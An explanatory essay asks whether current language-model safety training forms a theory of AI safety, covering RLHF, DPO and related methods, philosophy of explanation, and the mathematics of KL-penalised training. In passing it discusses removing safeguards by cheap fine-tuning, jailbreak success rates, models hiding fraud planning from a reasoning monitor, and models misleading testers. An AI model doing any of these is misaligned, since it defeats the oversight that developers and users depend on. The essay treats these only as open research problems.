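# Whether current safety techniques for language models add up to a unifying theory of AI safety

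## How language models are trained to be safe, and the claim that this is not a theory

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them in stages, and the later stages are partly meant to stop a model from helping with crimes, abusing its users or working against the people who run it. AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. At companies that build chatbots, much of the day-to-day safety work consists of this later training, tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

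Safety training obviously changes how a chatbot behaves, since it refuses many requests that it would have gone along with had its developers stopped halfway. Critics mostly accept this, but they object that the methods correct behaviour case by case, so nobody can say in general and in advance when a system trained with them is safe. In their view, the field has techniques but no theory. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the techniques do to a model.

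### From raw text to a refusal

Suppose a user asks a language model to write an email that looks as if it comes from their neighbour's bank, so that the neighbour will send them her password. This example shows what each stage of training contributes.

Language models are first pretrained on a very large corpus, where they learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to the RLHF Book's 2026 lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a trillion tokens of text take up about 3 to 5 terabytes, and laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times more data than the model finally uses. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering requests. In the lecture's example, the prompt is the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's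 Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

A base model that receives the bank request might therefore write the email, since the corpus contains plenty of fraudulent emails. It might also produce three more requests, as if the line came from a list, or a moderator's warning, as if it came from a forum. None of these would be a judgement about fraud. Developers can intervene even during pretraining. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a survey of technical safety research, lists removing harmful content from the pretraining data as a way to build safety in from the start. But this can also remove useful knowledge, since a model needs to have read about bank fraud to help people recognise it.

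Pretraining produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *We have no science of safe AI*, a report by Janků, Reddel and colleagues for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that Llama 3.1 405B has over 400 billion weights and that they have no human-readable form. An engineer cannot look up what the model has learned about fraud and edit it. The practical way to change what the model does is to train it further.

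Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of further training. Developers collect example prompts and pair each with the answer they want. The bank request, for example, might be paired with a short refusal and an offer to explain how such scams work. The model then practises predicting each answer word by word, as it did with the corpus. The RLHF Book, the textbook that accompanies the lecture, describes this as the stage that teaches format and prepares the model to follow instructions. According to a textbook chapter from the publisher Manning, SFT supplies knowledge and style but "does not change the model's incentives". The model has learned to copy good answers, but its training has not yet pushed it towards answers that people judge to be good.

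This training requires a way to judge answers in bulk, which a second model, the reward model, provides. Human raters first look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. If one answer contains the finished email and the other declines, they choose the refusal. If both decline but one also lectures the user, they may well choose the shorter one. The reward model is trained on many such comparisons until it can score any answer, including those no rater saw. Its scores are guesses about what the raters would have preferred. Janků and colleagues list what can go wrong at this stage: raters are inconsistent and biased, some may be malicious, and a single score tends to favour the majority's opinion over everyone else's.

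In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Refusals of the bank request score well and become common, while answers that contain a usable email score badly and become rare. Nobody has to write example answers for this step, which is convenient but also leads to a well-known weakness, because the process rewards what evaluators rate highly, whether or not it is good. An answer that sounds scrupulous but includes a workable template could score well. The early recipe consisted only of SFT, a reward model and then optimisation. Developers now treat RLHF as one component of a longer process that they call post-training.

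AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that works from written principles. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its version constitutional AI. One principle might be "do not help anyone deceive another person for gain." The model checks its draft of the bank email against the principle, finds a conflict and prefers the refusal, and that preference feeds into training as a rater's would. A principle can also cover cases no rater has seen, such as a fake text message from the tax office. But the model has to interpret the principle, and Janków and colleagues warn that a model may follow the wording of its rules but miss their intent. If the bank's own security trainer asks for a sample scam email to show the staff, the principle about deception for gain does not obviously settle what the model should do.

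Safety training is the common name for using SFT, RLHF and their variants to make a model refuse, avoid or stop harmful behaviour. After this training, the model declines to write the bank email but is still able to write it. Janků and colleagues stress that RLHF suppresses a dangerous capability without removing it, so safety depends heavily on how widely the suppression holds.

### Safety is wider than alignment

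"Safe" and "aligned" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably, and the critics' claim is hard to assess without separating them. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, defines technical alignment as ensuring that a system's behaviour matches intended specifications. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on extinction-level risks from AI, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity. This makes explicit what the funder's definition leaves implicit, that a system is always aligned with somebody. A model that wrote the bank email would be aligned with the fraudster but unsafe for the neighbour, who would still lose her savings.

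Safety depends on whether harm occurs, whatever causes or prevents it. A model with very bad dispositions may do no damage because it has no email account, or because a bank's filter catches its message. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay from the early days of chatbots, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar distinguished methods that modify the model from "sociotechnical" ways of limiting harm, and complained that people had come to treat RLHF as a cure for everything. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a survey, describes alignment as "only one class of strategy to achieve AI safety". Janků and colleagues list seven goals for a safe model, including alignment with human values, human control, transparency, and monitoring with fail-safes. They hold that a developer must meet all seven before anyone can have confidence in the model.

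So a theory of alignment would not be a complete theory of safety. A perfect account of which values a model learns in training would leave open what happens when two well-behaved models work together, or when a thief copies the weights and retrains them. Schmidt Sciences organizes the introduction to its agenda around misalignment, roughly a system's reliable pursuit of something its developers or users did not intend, but the agenda also covers failures of evaluation, oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, and risks from many agents interacting. Critics of safety training tend to draw conclusions about safety from arguments about alignment. This is partly fair, because alignment is part of safety and a theory of safety that lacks an account of it is incomplete, but supplying that account would still leave the other risks unexplained.

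### What the critics say is missing

The critics describe the problem in different terms. Schmidt Sciences writes that frontier AI development, which includes more than safety training, "resembles alchemy more than a mature science" because researchers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties emerge. Janků and colleagues contrast "reactive fixes" with predictive, systematic understanding. *The Compendium*, in which Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction, compares RLHF, fine-tuning and other techniques to whack-a-mole. It argues that such fixes teach a system not to display a problem behaviour but do not fundamentally repair it. All three criticisms concern what can be called a "point fix", a change that corrects the cases it was trained or tested on but comes with no account of which other cases it corrects.

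They differ over what would be better. Schmidt Sciences asks for a clear notion of what it means for a model to be misaligned and how far current models are, a description of the failures, the mechanisms that produce them, and forecasts of how they change as models grow more capable. Without these, the funder writes in its agenda, "we discover failures post-deployment and patch symptoms without addressing root causes". The "we" applies this criticism to the whole research community, not just the companies. Understanding the mechanisms would not be enough to answer it, because a researcher could know exactly which internal features produce a refusal and still be unable to forecast whether the next, larger model will have them.

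Janků and colleagues want foundational theories that let developers anticipate risks, and a stated level at which a model counts as safe enough. To see whether such a level could be set today, they borrowed a scheme from the safety standards for car electronics, which combines the severity of a possible failure, its likelihood and the user's ability to control the situation. They could at least discuss severity, but the scheme needs all three factors. They found no sound estimate of likelihood, because no one can confidently infer the future behaviour of so opaque a system, and no standard measure of controllability.

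Leahy and colleagues go furthest, writing that humanity lacks a formal theory of intelligence itself and has to rely on the observation that AI capabilities keep rising. They judge that technical safety work is not on track and put their hopes in global governance.

The think tank's report presents its evidence technique by technique. RLHF leaves capabilities in place, and researchers have removed a model's safeguards with a little extra fine-tuning, for perhaps 200 dollars. Tests for dangerous capabilities sample only a few of the ways a model could show them, and small changes to a prompt's wording or format can alter the result. Training a model not to use dangerous knowledge discourages its use, perhaps reversibly, but doesn't remove the knowledge. Removing it is an unsolved problem, and even a successful removal would be "more like a patch", because a stronger model may be able to work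 out the same thing again from first principles. Interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, can so far identify features only after they have formed. Schmidt Sciences similarly concludes that current training methods improve behaviour on familiar inputs, often through "surface-level shaping" that fails on novel or hostile ones.

Some of this evidence supports the charge better than the rest, because a technique can be weak but well understood, or dependable for reasons nobody knows. Biased raters and the possibility that a thief could retrain stolen weights are weaknesses in RLHF, but they are little evidence about whether a theory exists. The findings that bear on theory are those where nobody could have predicted how far a correction would extend. The sources are also limited or slanted. The report by Janků and colleagues draws on work up to August 2024, so it describes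 an earlier generation of models. A funder's call for proposals will naturally focus on what remains unknown, and *The Compendium* is a work of advocacy. These problems don't make the complaint wrong, but they are a reason to restate it as an argument that can be checked step by step.

### The argument in four premises

1. **Safety training corrects sampled behaviour.** Developers act on the answers that they, their raters or their judging models happened to examine: the bank email, some paraphrases of it, and whatever else the training prompts contained. A defender of current methods would deny that the samples are all that such training targets, because developers can use them to instil a stable character from which good conduct in particular cases follows.

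2. **Samples do not settle behaviour elsewhere.** A model that has learned not to help people deceive others will refuse the bank request, and so will a model that has merely learned to avoid emails mentioning banks and passwords. Schmidt Sciences calls this underspecification: many solutions satisfy the training objective on familiar inputs, and the training process may favour one that fails on others. A defender would deny that the ambiguity matters much in practice, on the ground that models do carry their refusals over to new cases.

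3. **Nothing known predicts how corrections extend or combine.** Take a model that refuses to write the bank email, give it an email account and tell it to get the password by itself. Or train it for another month on customer-service conversations. The record of its safety training does not tell anyone whether the refusal survives. A defender would deny that the ignorance is so complete, and would point to regularities that experiments have already turned up.

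4. **A theory of safety must predict this.** An explanation that arrives after each failure does not tell a developer what to expect from the next model. A defender would deny that safety has to wait for a theory of this kind, since repeated testing and correction may be enough.

If all four hold, current safety training does not amount to a theory of AI safety, however useful it may be. Confidence in a model beyond the cases its developers tested would then have to come from something other than the training method. This does not imply that any particular model is dangerous.

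Appealing to character solves less than it first seems to. Lambert (2026), who wrote the RLHF textbook, describes character training as an effort to put traits and values into the weights so that one consistent persona underlies every conversation. He also says that the public literature has left it largely unexplored as of mid-2026, and that it needs no new algorithms. Developers therefore still train a character with samples of text. The model could draw a different lesson from those samples, but whether it does is a question of generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

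A finite set of examples never fixes a system's behaviour on all other inputs, but this is also true of systems that translate French, and few people conclude that machine translation is hopeless. The critics therefore need to show that safety corrections fail to carry over often enough, or unpredictably enough, to matter. Logic alone can't settle that, so experiments are needed. One reader of *The Compendium* asked what the whack-a-mole charge was based on, since avoidance of bad behaviour does seem to generalise in practice. Another replied with experiments on chat models that developers had turned into agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools.

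The strong version of the claim about prediction is that "nothing known" can predict how a model will behave under new conditions. Schmidt Sciences makes a weaker claim. Its agenda describes a "limited ability" to predict such behaviour, and its grant programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, says that mitigations do not generalise *reliably* from one model family, setting or level of capability to another. The weaker version is easier to defend and is enough to support the argument. The claim about prediction is also the part of the argument most exposed to new results. For example, a rule that correctly forecast, before training, which refusals would survive the move from chat to agents would be enough to refute the strong version.

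Someone could accept that these techniques are not a theory and still doubt that the lack of one matters. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that he does not believe alignment is missing just "one clever idea". He wants to find ways, through repeated experiments, to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intentions, and he does not think current alignment is good enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will suffice, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), which takes the opposite view. Neither man is waiting for a theory, though they disagree about how much work remains.

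## What a theory of AI safety would have to supply

Critics who say that safety training lacks a theory should explain what one would look like. People in this field use the word "theory" for anything from a hunch about why a technique works to a theorem, and they easily confuse a theory with a fix, a method or a paradigm. A developer can have all three and still be unable to predict whether next month's model will refuse to write the bank email.

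### Fixes, methods, paradigms and theories

The crudest defence against the bank email is a point fix, a filter that blocks every request containing the word "password". Anyone can work out exactly which requests the filter blocks, but the developer wanted to stop fraud and has no account of which frauds it stops. The filter lets through a request for the neighbour's "login details", as well as the original request in Portuguese, and it blocks a pensioner who asks how to choose a strong password.

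A model that has learned to refuse in safety training will usually do better. It will probably refuse the request for login details, and quite possibly the Portuguese one. Safety training is a method, because developers can repeat it for any topic by collecting new examples and training again, but its results can still be point fixes.

Suppose someone found a rule that predicts which refusals survive a change of language. One hypothetical rule is that a refusal learned in English carries over to any language that made up more than a certain share of the pretraining text. Before anyone used the model in Portuguese or Welsh, a developer could use this rule to predict where the refusal would hold and where it needed more work, though the rule itself would not block any requests. It would be a small piece of theory. A unifying theory would be one set of principles that explains why different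 safety measures work or fail and predicts the results in new cases, whereas a rule about languages doesn't cover agents or later training, for example.

A paradigm belongs to a community of researchers rather than to a system. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the word famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used it for what members of a mature field share: assumptions, a sense of which problems deserve work, and standards for judging solutions. Sharing these lets researchers concentrate on solving puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science.

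Alignment researchers often call their own field "pre-paradigmatic". A specialist in computational complexity can open a paper by a stranger, recognise the kind of result and see where it fits. Readers of alignment research tend to place a new piece by its author and the school the author belongs to. Some people expect this to clear up as the field matures, and others want to hurry it along. Opponents of hurrying give two reasons. A paradigm that centred on some deep abstraction, such as what it is to be an agent, might take decades to bear on real systems. One that fixed the problem itself would lock in today's guesses about what AI systems will be like and what good behaviour means. They would rather let several definitions of "AI" and of "well-behaved" compete, with each proposed solution stating which pair it assumes. (When a critic objected that this was itself a loose sort of paradigm,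 its proponent more or less agreed.)

The label "pre-paradigmatic" fits only part of the field. Post-training already has most of Kuhn's marks of a paradigm, including a common recipe, shared datasets and accepted benchmarks. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on it "in some sense". Safety training can have a paradigm and still lack a theory, because researchers can agree on how to score refusals without knowing which refusals will last.

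### Whether a theory has to unify

Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that the purpose of scientific explanation is unification, because we understand more when we have to accept fewer independent facts. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts about gases: how pressure, volume and temperature are related (the Boyle–Charles law), how fast gases diffuse (Graham's law), and how much heat they absorb. The kinetic theory derives all three from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also explain the orbits of the planets and the fall of a stone. If the theory had explained only the Boyle–Charles law, Friedman says, it would have replaced one brute fact with another.

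Counting facts turns out to be awkward, because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman's answer is that a law really counts as several if it splits into parts that someone could have good grounds to accept without having good grounds to accept the whole. He calls a law that does not split in this way atomic. The size of a set of laws A, written K-card(A), is then the smallest number of atomic laws that together are logically equivalent to A. K stands for everything the scientific community currently accepts. A law S reduces the set A if

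K-card(A ∪ {S}) < K-card(A)

and S explains another law if that law is among its independently acceptable consequences and S reduces the set of all such consequences. Joining the Boyle–Charles law to Graham's law leaves the count at two, so the combination explains neither. The laws of mechanics bring the count down. Friedman concedes that he has nothing very illuminating to say about what makes one law acceptable independently of another, which is a real gap, but the definition does catch the obvious cheat.

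By this standard, a manual with fifty fixes for fifty failures is a list of separate claims. The hypothetical rule about languages would be more like the Boyle–Charles law, a useful regularity that itself needs explaining. AI safety would have something like the kinetic theory of gases if a single principle explained that rule, what happens to a model's refusals after a month of customer-service training, and why models behave differently in chat than as agents.

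Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, proposed in 1981 that the best theory derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, rather than the fewest laws. This standard can also be met trivially, because the pattern "P, therefore P" yields every truth. Kitcher therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning that few arguments fit them. AI safety would benefit from the same requirement, because an explanation such as "The model learned the wrong lesson from its training data" fits any possible failure and so cannot predict which ones will occur.

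In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), Cartwright denies that good sciences have to unify. She borrows Otto Neurath's example of a thousand-dollar bill swept across a city square by the wind. Mechanics has a model of gravity's pull on the bill but no model of its flight. Believers in universal law reply that the wind consists of particles, which must push on the bill as particles always do. Cartwright calls this faith until somebody builds a model that gets the motion right. Aeroplanes do behave as modelled, because engineers build them to fit models that already work. *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014) quotes the opening claim of her later book, *The Dappled World*, that the laws describing our world are "a patchwork, not a pyramid".

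If Cartwright is right, one theory of AI safety is too much to ask for. A dozen local laws might be enough, one for languages, another for fine-tuning and so on, as long as people knew where each stopped applying. But the local laws she admires hold because somebody controls the circumstances. Her *Introduction* traces dependable regularities to arrangements of parts that something shields from interference, as a casing shields a battery. A firm that installs a language model behind six buttons on a ticket machine has built something like this. If the same model is opened to the public through a chat box, it is much less shielded, because users now supply the circumstances and some of them are hostile.

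Her example from optical fibre also raises a doubt about current safety techniques. Certain pulses of light keep their shape over long distances, but only when two opposite distortions cancel out, which requires the laser to match the fibre. When engineers first tried this in 1980, their equipment happened to match well enough. They could easily have concluded that any good fibre would keep pulses stable. A model's refusals may likewise have held up so far because the prompts people happened to type resembled the ones used in training.

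The test below therefore doesn't require a single law. A patchwork that met all five of its requirements would pass. The test is meant for comparing techniques and theories, and is based on what critics say is missing. The field has not adopted it as a standard, and someone else might reasonably choose a different set of requirements.

### Target: safe in what respect, and for whom

A theory of AI safety has to specify what property makes a system safe and whose safety counts. Two readers who disagree about politics can test the definition by using it to sort the same transcripts into safe and unsafe. They should sort them in much the same way, even if one of them thinks the definition is bad.

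Many claims about AI do not supply what a theory of safety needs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives based on the company's claim that constitutional AI is value-aligned, with no independent evaluation. (The paper's source is a piece by one of its co-authors.) An archivist cannot learn from the term "value-aligned" which outputs to expect or whose values determined them.

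The paper's main evidence is a survey of the research literature. The survey started with four heavily cited papers on learning from human feedback and assistant training, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two annotators answered a list of questions about each paper. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, typically a choice between two answers. In some papers, another language model made the choice. The annotators also found that 91% of the papers did not identify any particular group of humans whose values the system should follow.

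The survey is good evidence that the literature is vague about values, but weaker evidence of how vague it is. The four starting papers helped to establish training on preferences, so the papers descended from them were likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues put agreement between annotators at around 85% overall, but the fifteen agreement rates in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, annotators agreed only 51% of the time. The result about preferences, with 85.5% agreement, is more reliable than the one about definitions, with 75.1%. The agreement on definitions is not much better than chance, given how often both annotators would say "no" anyway.

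The underlying disagreement is about whether "human values" refers to anything definite enough to aim at. Smart and colleagues think the usual method assumes, without saying so, the economic view that values are stable, individual and measurable, and that a person's choices reveal them. They would rather start from anthropology, which treats values as taking shape in particular societies and situations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes a related idea, "thick" models of value.

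*Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a person's wish for meaningful connection, which becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a daily user count for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. A thick model would preserve what the person originally wanted.

Others think that safety research can set the question aside. Burns and colleagues (2023) write, "No need to solve human values." They assume that developers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes without first settling the philosophical questions. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, claim only that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

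Burns and colleagues seem to be right that a safety target doesn't have to be "human values". It can be something definite, such as "no usable scam email reaches the person who asked for it" or a short list of catastrophes. But someone still has to decide whose preferences a narrower target should serve. The bank's security trainer wants the sample email and the neighbour would rather it did not exist, and more feedback cannot reveal which of them the rule is for. The objection from Smart and colleagues is therefore strongest against claims about aligning AI with humanity, and much weaker against a developer who states whose preferences were used, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

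The survey also cites Marcus Arvan (2024), who argues that alignment is impossible because training is underspecified, leaving infinitely many misaligned patterns a model could fall into. The number of such patterns does not by itself show that alignment is impossible, since the outcome depends on which patterns training favours.

### Generalisation, pressure, composition and evidence

A theory of AI safety has to predict how a model will generalise to inputs unlike its training examples. A fair test requires writing down the prediction before the experiment, for a kind of change that nobody has tried, and including some cases where the theory predicts that safety training will fail. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but complies in Welsh. The explanation that the safety data contained too little Welsh fails this requirement if nobody could have used it beforehand to predict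 that the model would fail in Welsh but not in Portuguese.

A theory of AI safety would also have to predict what happens under pressure, as optimisation and capability grow. Developers train harder towards a score, attackers search longer for a prompt that works, and a more capable model finds more ways of finishing a task. Friedman notes that a barometer lets people predict a storm without understanding it. That is enough for a sailor, because nobody tries to improve the weather by moving the needle, but developers do something close to it when they train on their own indicators. For example, if a monitor flags plans for fraud in a model's written reasoning and training penalises the flagged passages, the flags become rare. The theory would have to let developers determine whether the model had stopped planning fraud or had only changed its wording. It would also have to use results from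 small models and light training to forecast the point at which a larger model's score stops reflecting its behaviour.

Much of the disagreement over whether alignment is an ordinary science is about this requirement. Nobody can run experiments on systems that do not exist yet. Views range from the belief that methods which align today's systems will also align far more capable ones to the belief that success today is no evidence about those future systems. Most researchers are somewhere in between. With a theory of pressure, they could work out how much a result on a weaker system shows about a more capable one, which at present they largely have to guess.

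A theory of AI safety would also have to address composition, by predicting what several safety measures achieve together and how much of their effect remains after later changes to the model. If refusal training and an output filter each miss one harmful request in a hundred, the pair might miss one in ten thousand, provided that their failures are independent. If both miss the same requests, the pair still misses one in a hundred. A developer who multiplies the two rates without grounds for assuming independence has not met this requirement. Cartwright's caution about combining physical forces applies here too. Experience supports physicists' rules for combining gravity with electric charge only where nothing left out of the formula interferes, and some effects may have no rule of combination at all.

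A theory of AI safety would have to specify what test evidence would justify relying on a system, and which result would make a developer hold it back. Developers can set out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After n test requests with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so 3,000 requests without a failure support a rate under one in a thousand. A service with a million such requests a day could still have up to a thousand failures daily at that rate. This bound also holds only if real requests resemble the test requests, which statistics cannot guarantee.

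Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* discusses a well-known puzzle about explanation. Anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the height of the sun and the laws of light, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a clean test record can be evidence about a model without explaining its behavior, and it supports a conclusion only for someone who knows how the test conditions affect the result. A developer who reports only the score and cannot say what would change it does not meet the requirement, however good the score is.

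None of the five requirements includes an account of the mechanism inside the model. Such an account might well be the best way to meet them, especially under pressure, but a theory that made the right forecasts without one should get credit for those forecasts.

### The theory that current practice assumes

Developers may have a theory they have not written down. Arb Research describes the mainstream approach as "iterative alignment", which means nudging base models by optimising their output, and lists the assumptions under which it would make sense. Those assumptions are sorted below under the five requirements.

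| Requirement | Assumptions that Arb Research lists | A finding that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Noise in the data does not rule out human preferences | Models learn the raters' quirks where these differ from what people want on reflection |
| Generalisation | Models learn roughly human concepts; alignment is a superficial feature; training for wanted behaviour also teaches a model to avoid unwanted behaviour | A model refuses in chat and complies as an agent |
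| Pressure | Language models do not seem very dangerous, though they might scale to general intelligence; things go smoothly; the relevant capabilities are harder than alignment; no separate goal-seeking process ("mesaoptimiser") forms inside the model; the model simulates no agents | A dangerous ability appears suddenly between one model and the next |
| Composition | None | |
| Evidence | Deceiving people at the first attempt is hard; perhaps a model's thoughts are translucent | A model misleads its testers with no earlier, clumsier attempts |

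Some of the sorting is debatable. The assumption about human concepts could go under target, since a model whose concept of harm differs from ours has a different target. Arb Research also says that it is not a specialist in most of what it covers and that it spent about two hours on each entry, so the list is an outsider's reconstruction, and a given laboratory might reject much of it. The review names eight general critiques of the approach, including one by Alfour, who co-wrote *The Compendium*.

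Still, the list makes claims that could turn out false, and if they are all true, the mainstream approach looks sensible. It falls short of a unifying theory for the reason Friedman gave about joining laws together. Its dozen or so claims follow from no common principle, and a person could accept most of them individually while rejecting the rest. The claims are also qualitative, so a developer cannot tell from "generally smooth" how much larger the next model can be before the old tests are no longer very informative.

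The empty row also matters, because an approach that works by repeated correction depends on earlier corrections surviving later ones, and nothing on the list covers that. The closest candidate is the idea that alignment is superficial, but if a little training is enough to make a model behave well, a little more may be enough to undo it.

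## The mathematics that fine-tuning and RLHF share

Iterative alignment rests on a loose collection of assumptions, but its training methods share much of their mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and several newer techniques all shift a model's probabilities towards a target, and for RLHF the target has an exact formula. Researchers can use the formula to calculate how often a fully trained model should refuse a request and how a rating error would change that rate. If current safety techniques already have a unifying theory, this shared mathematics is the best candidate.

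### The objective and its solution

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and training changes those probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log[ p(y) / q(y) ]

The sum runs over all answers y. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q usually changes it.

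RLHF begins with a reference model, π₀, which is usually the model as SFT left it. For a given prompt, the reward model gives each answer a score r(y), and training looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average score of the answers that π produces, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes the average score would always give its single highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

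To find the best model, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute that for the reward in the objective, π₀ cancels and we are left with

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions.

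Answers to a request for a fraudulent bank email can be grouped into refusals and usable emails. Suppose the reference model refuses with probability 0.2 and complies with probability 0.8, and refusals score 1 and emails score 0. With β at 0.25, refusing has a weight of 0.2 × e⁴, or about 10.92, while complying keeps its weight of 0.8. The probability of complying falls to 0.8/11.72, or about 0.068.

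| | Probability of complying, correct scores | Probability of complying, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.995 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00018 | 0.99999 |

Compliance never reaches zero, however long training runs, because eliminating the last of it would raise the penalty by more than the reward. At β = 0.25, a model that always refused would score 0.598, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of about 0.40. The model that still complies 7% of the time scores 0.615. Even at β = 0.1, a service that received a million such requests a day would produce about 180 scam emails a day.

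The last column shows what happens when a rating error swaps the two scores. The mathematics works as well as before, but the model now almost always writes the email. Lowering β, which made the correctly rated model safer, makes this one less safe.

### How the other methods fit

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The reference model supplies the prior and the reward the evidence. In the example, the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of complying. The evidence favours refusing by e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which leaves odds of roughly 14 to 1 in favour of refusing. On this reading, β determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty keeps the update small.

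Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to skip the reward model. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The rearranged solution above expresses each reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The awkward term β log Z is the same for both answers, so it disappears from the difference:

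P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

DPO adjusts π to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under this expression. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO is much simpler to implement and makes training more stable.

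In the bank example, training at β = 0.25 raised the probability of refusing from 0.2 to 0.932 and lowered that of complying from 0.8 to 0.068. Putting those four probabilities into the expression inside σ recovers the original difference in reward, which was 1. A difference of 1 means that a rater prefers the refusal about 73% of the time. If every rater always chose the refusal, no finite difference would fit, and DPO would keep lowering the probability of complying towards zero. The remaining 0.068 in the table therefore depends on the rewards being finite.

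SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order, KL(data ‖ π), where "data" is the distribution of example answers. Since the examples are fixed, this means making them as probable as possible. SFT averages over the developer's examples, so it makes a scam email less probable only by making the examples more probable, because all the probabilities must add up to one. RLHF averages over the model's own answers, so a scam email the model writes gets a low score directly.

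Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence explains why RLHF works and that the reinforcement learning is almost incidental. As evidence, they note that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades a model's text, while a method that minimises a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. They also discuss output filters, which discard unacceptable answers and draw new ones. Such a filter multiplies the probability of unacceptable answers by zero, so an absolute rule can have a target of exactly zero. On this account, developers can fail by choosing the wrong target or by training a model that does not reach it.

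In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide answers into an aligned distribution, which for harmful requests consists of refusals, and an unaligned one. They then work out what each method's lowest possible loss measures. For KTO, a method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, the lowest loss is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. For BCO, which treats training as classification, it depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance. Both distances measure how easily someone could tell the two kinds of answer apart.

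They then prove that the best model under these methods has the form

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · h(R), where R = p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, p⁺ and p⁻ are the answer's probabilities under the aligned and unaligned distributions, and h is a function that never decreases. For BCO, h(R) = R^(1/β), which is the RLHF solution with log R as the reward. For DPO, Haldar and colleagues give a bound on the loss and a conjecture about the best model, but no proof.

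The framework does more than redescribe existing methods, because it led to a successful prediction. It implies that training works better if the data also mark refusals of harmless requests as bad answers. Haldar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on data with and without these labels. With all four methods they tried, the data with the labels cut the success rate of harmful prompts by between 30% and 59%.

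The paper's other results fit the theory less well. On Mistral-7B, harmful prompts succeeded 88% of the time after DPO, 40% after KTO, 3% after BCO and 2% after KLDO, a new method derived from the framework. KTO had a high failure rate even though it has the proven property. Either training missed the optimum, or an optimum on the training prompts did not carry over to the test prompts, and the theorem cannot distinguish between these explanations. The theory also predicts that training separates harmful from harmless prompts in the model's internal representations. Across five models, wider separation was associated with fewer successful attacks, but the correlation was only −0.44. On one version of Llama 2, BCO produced the least separation but was the only method to stop every attack.

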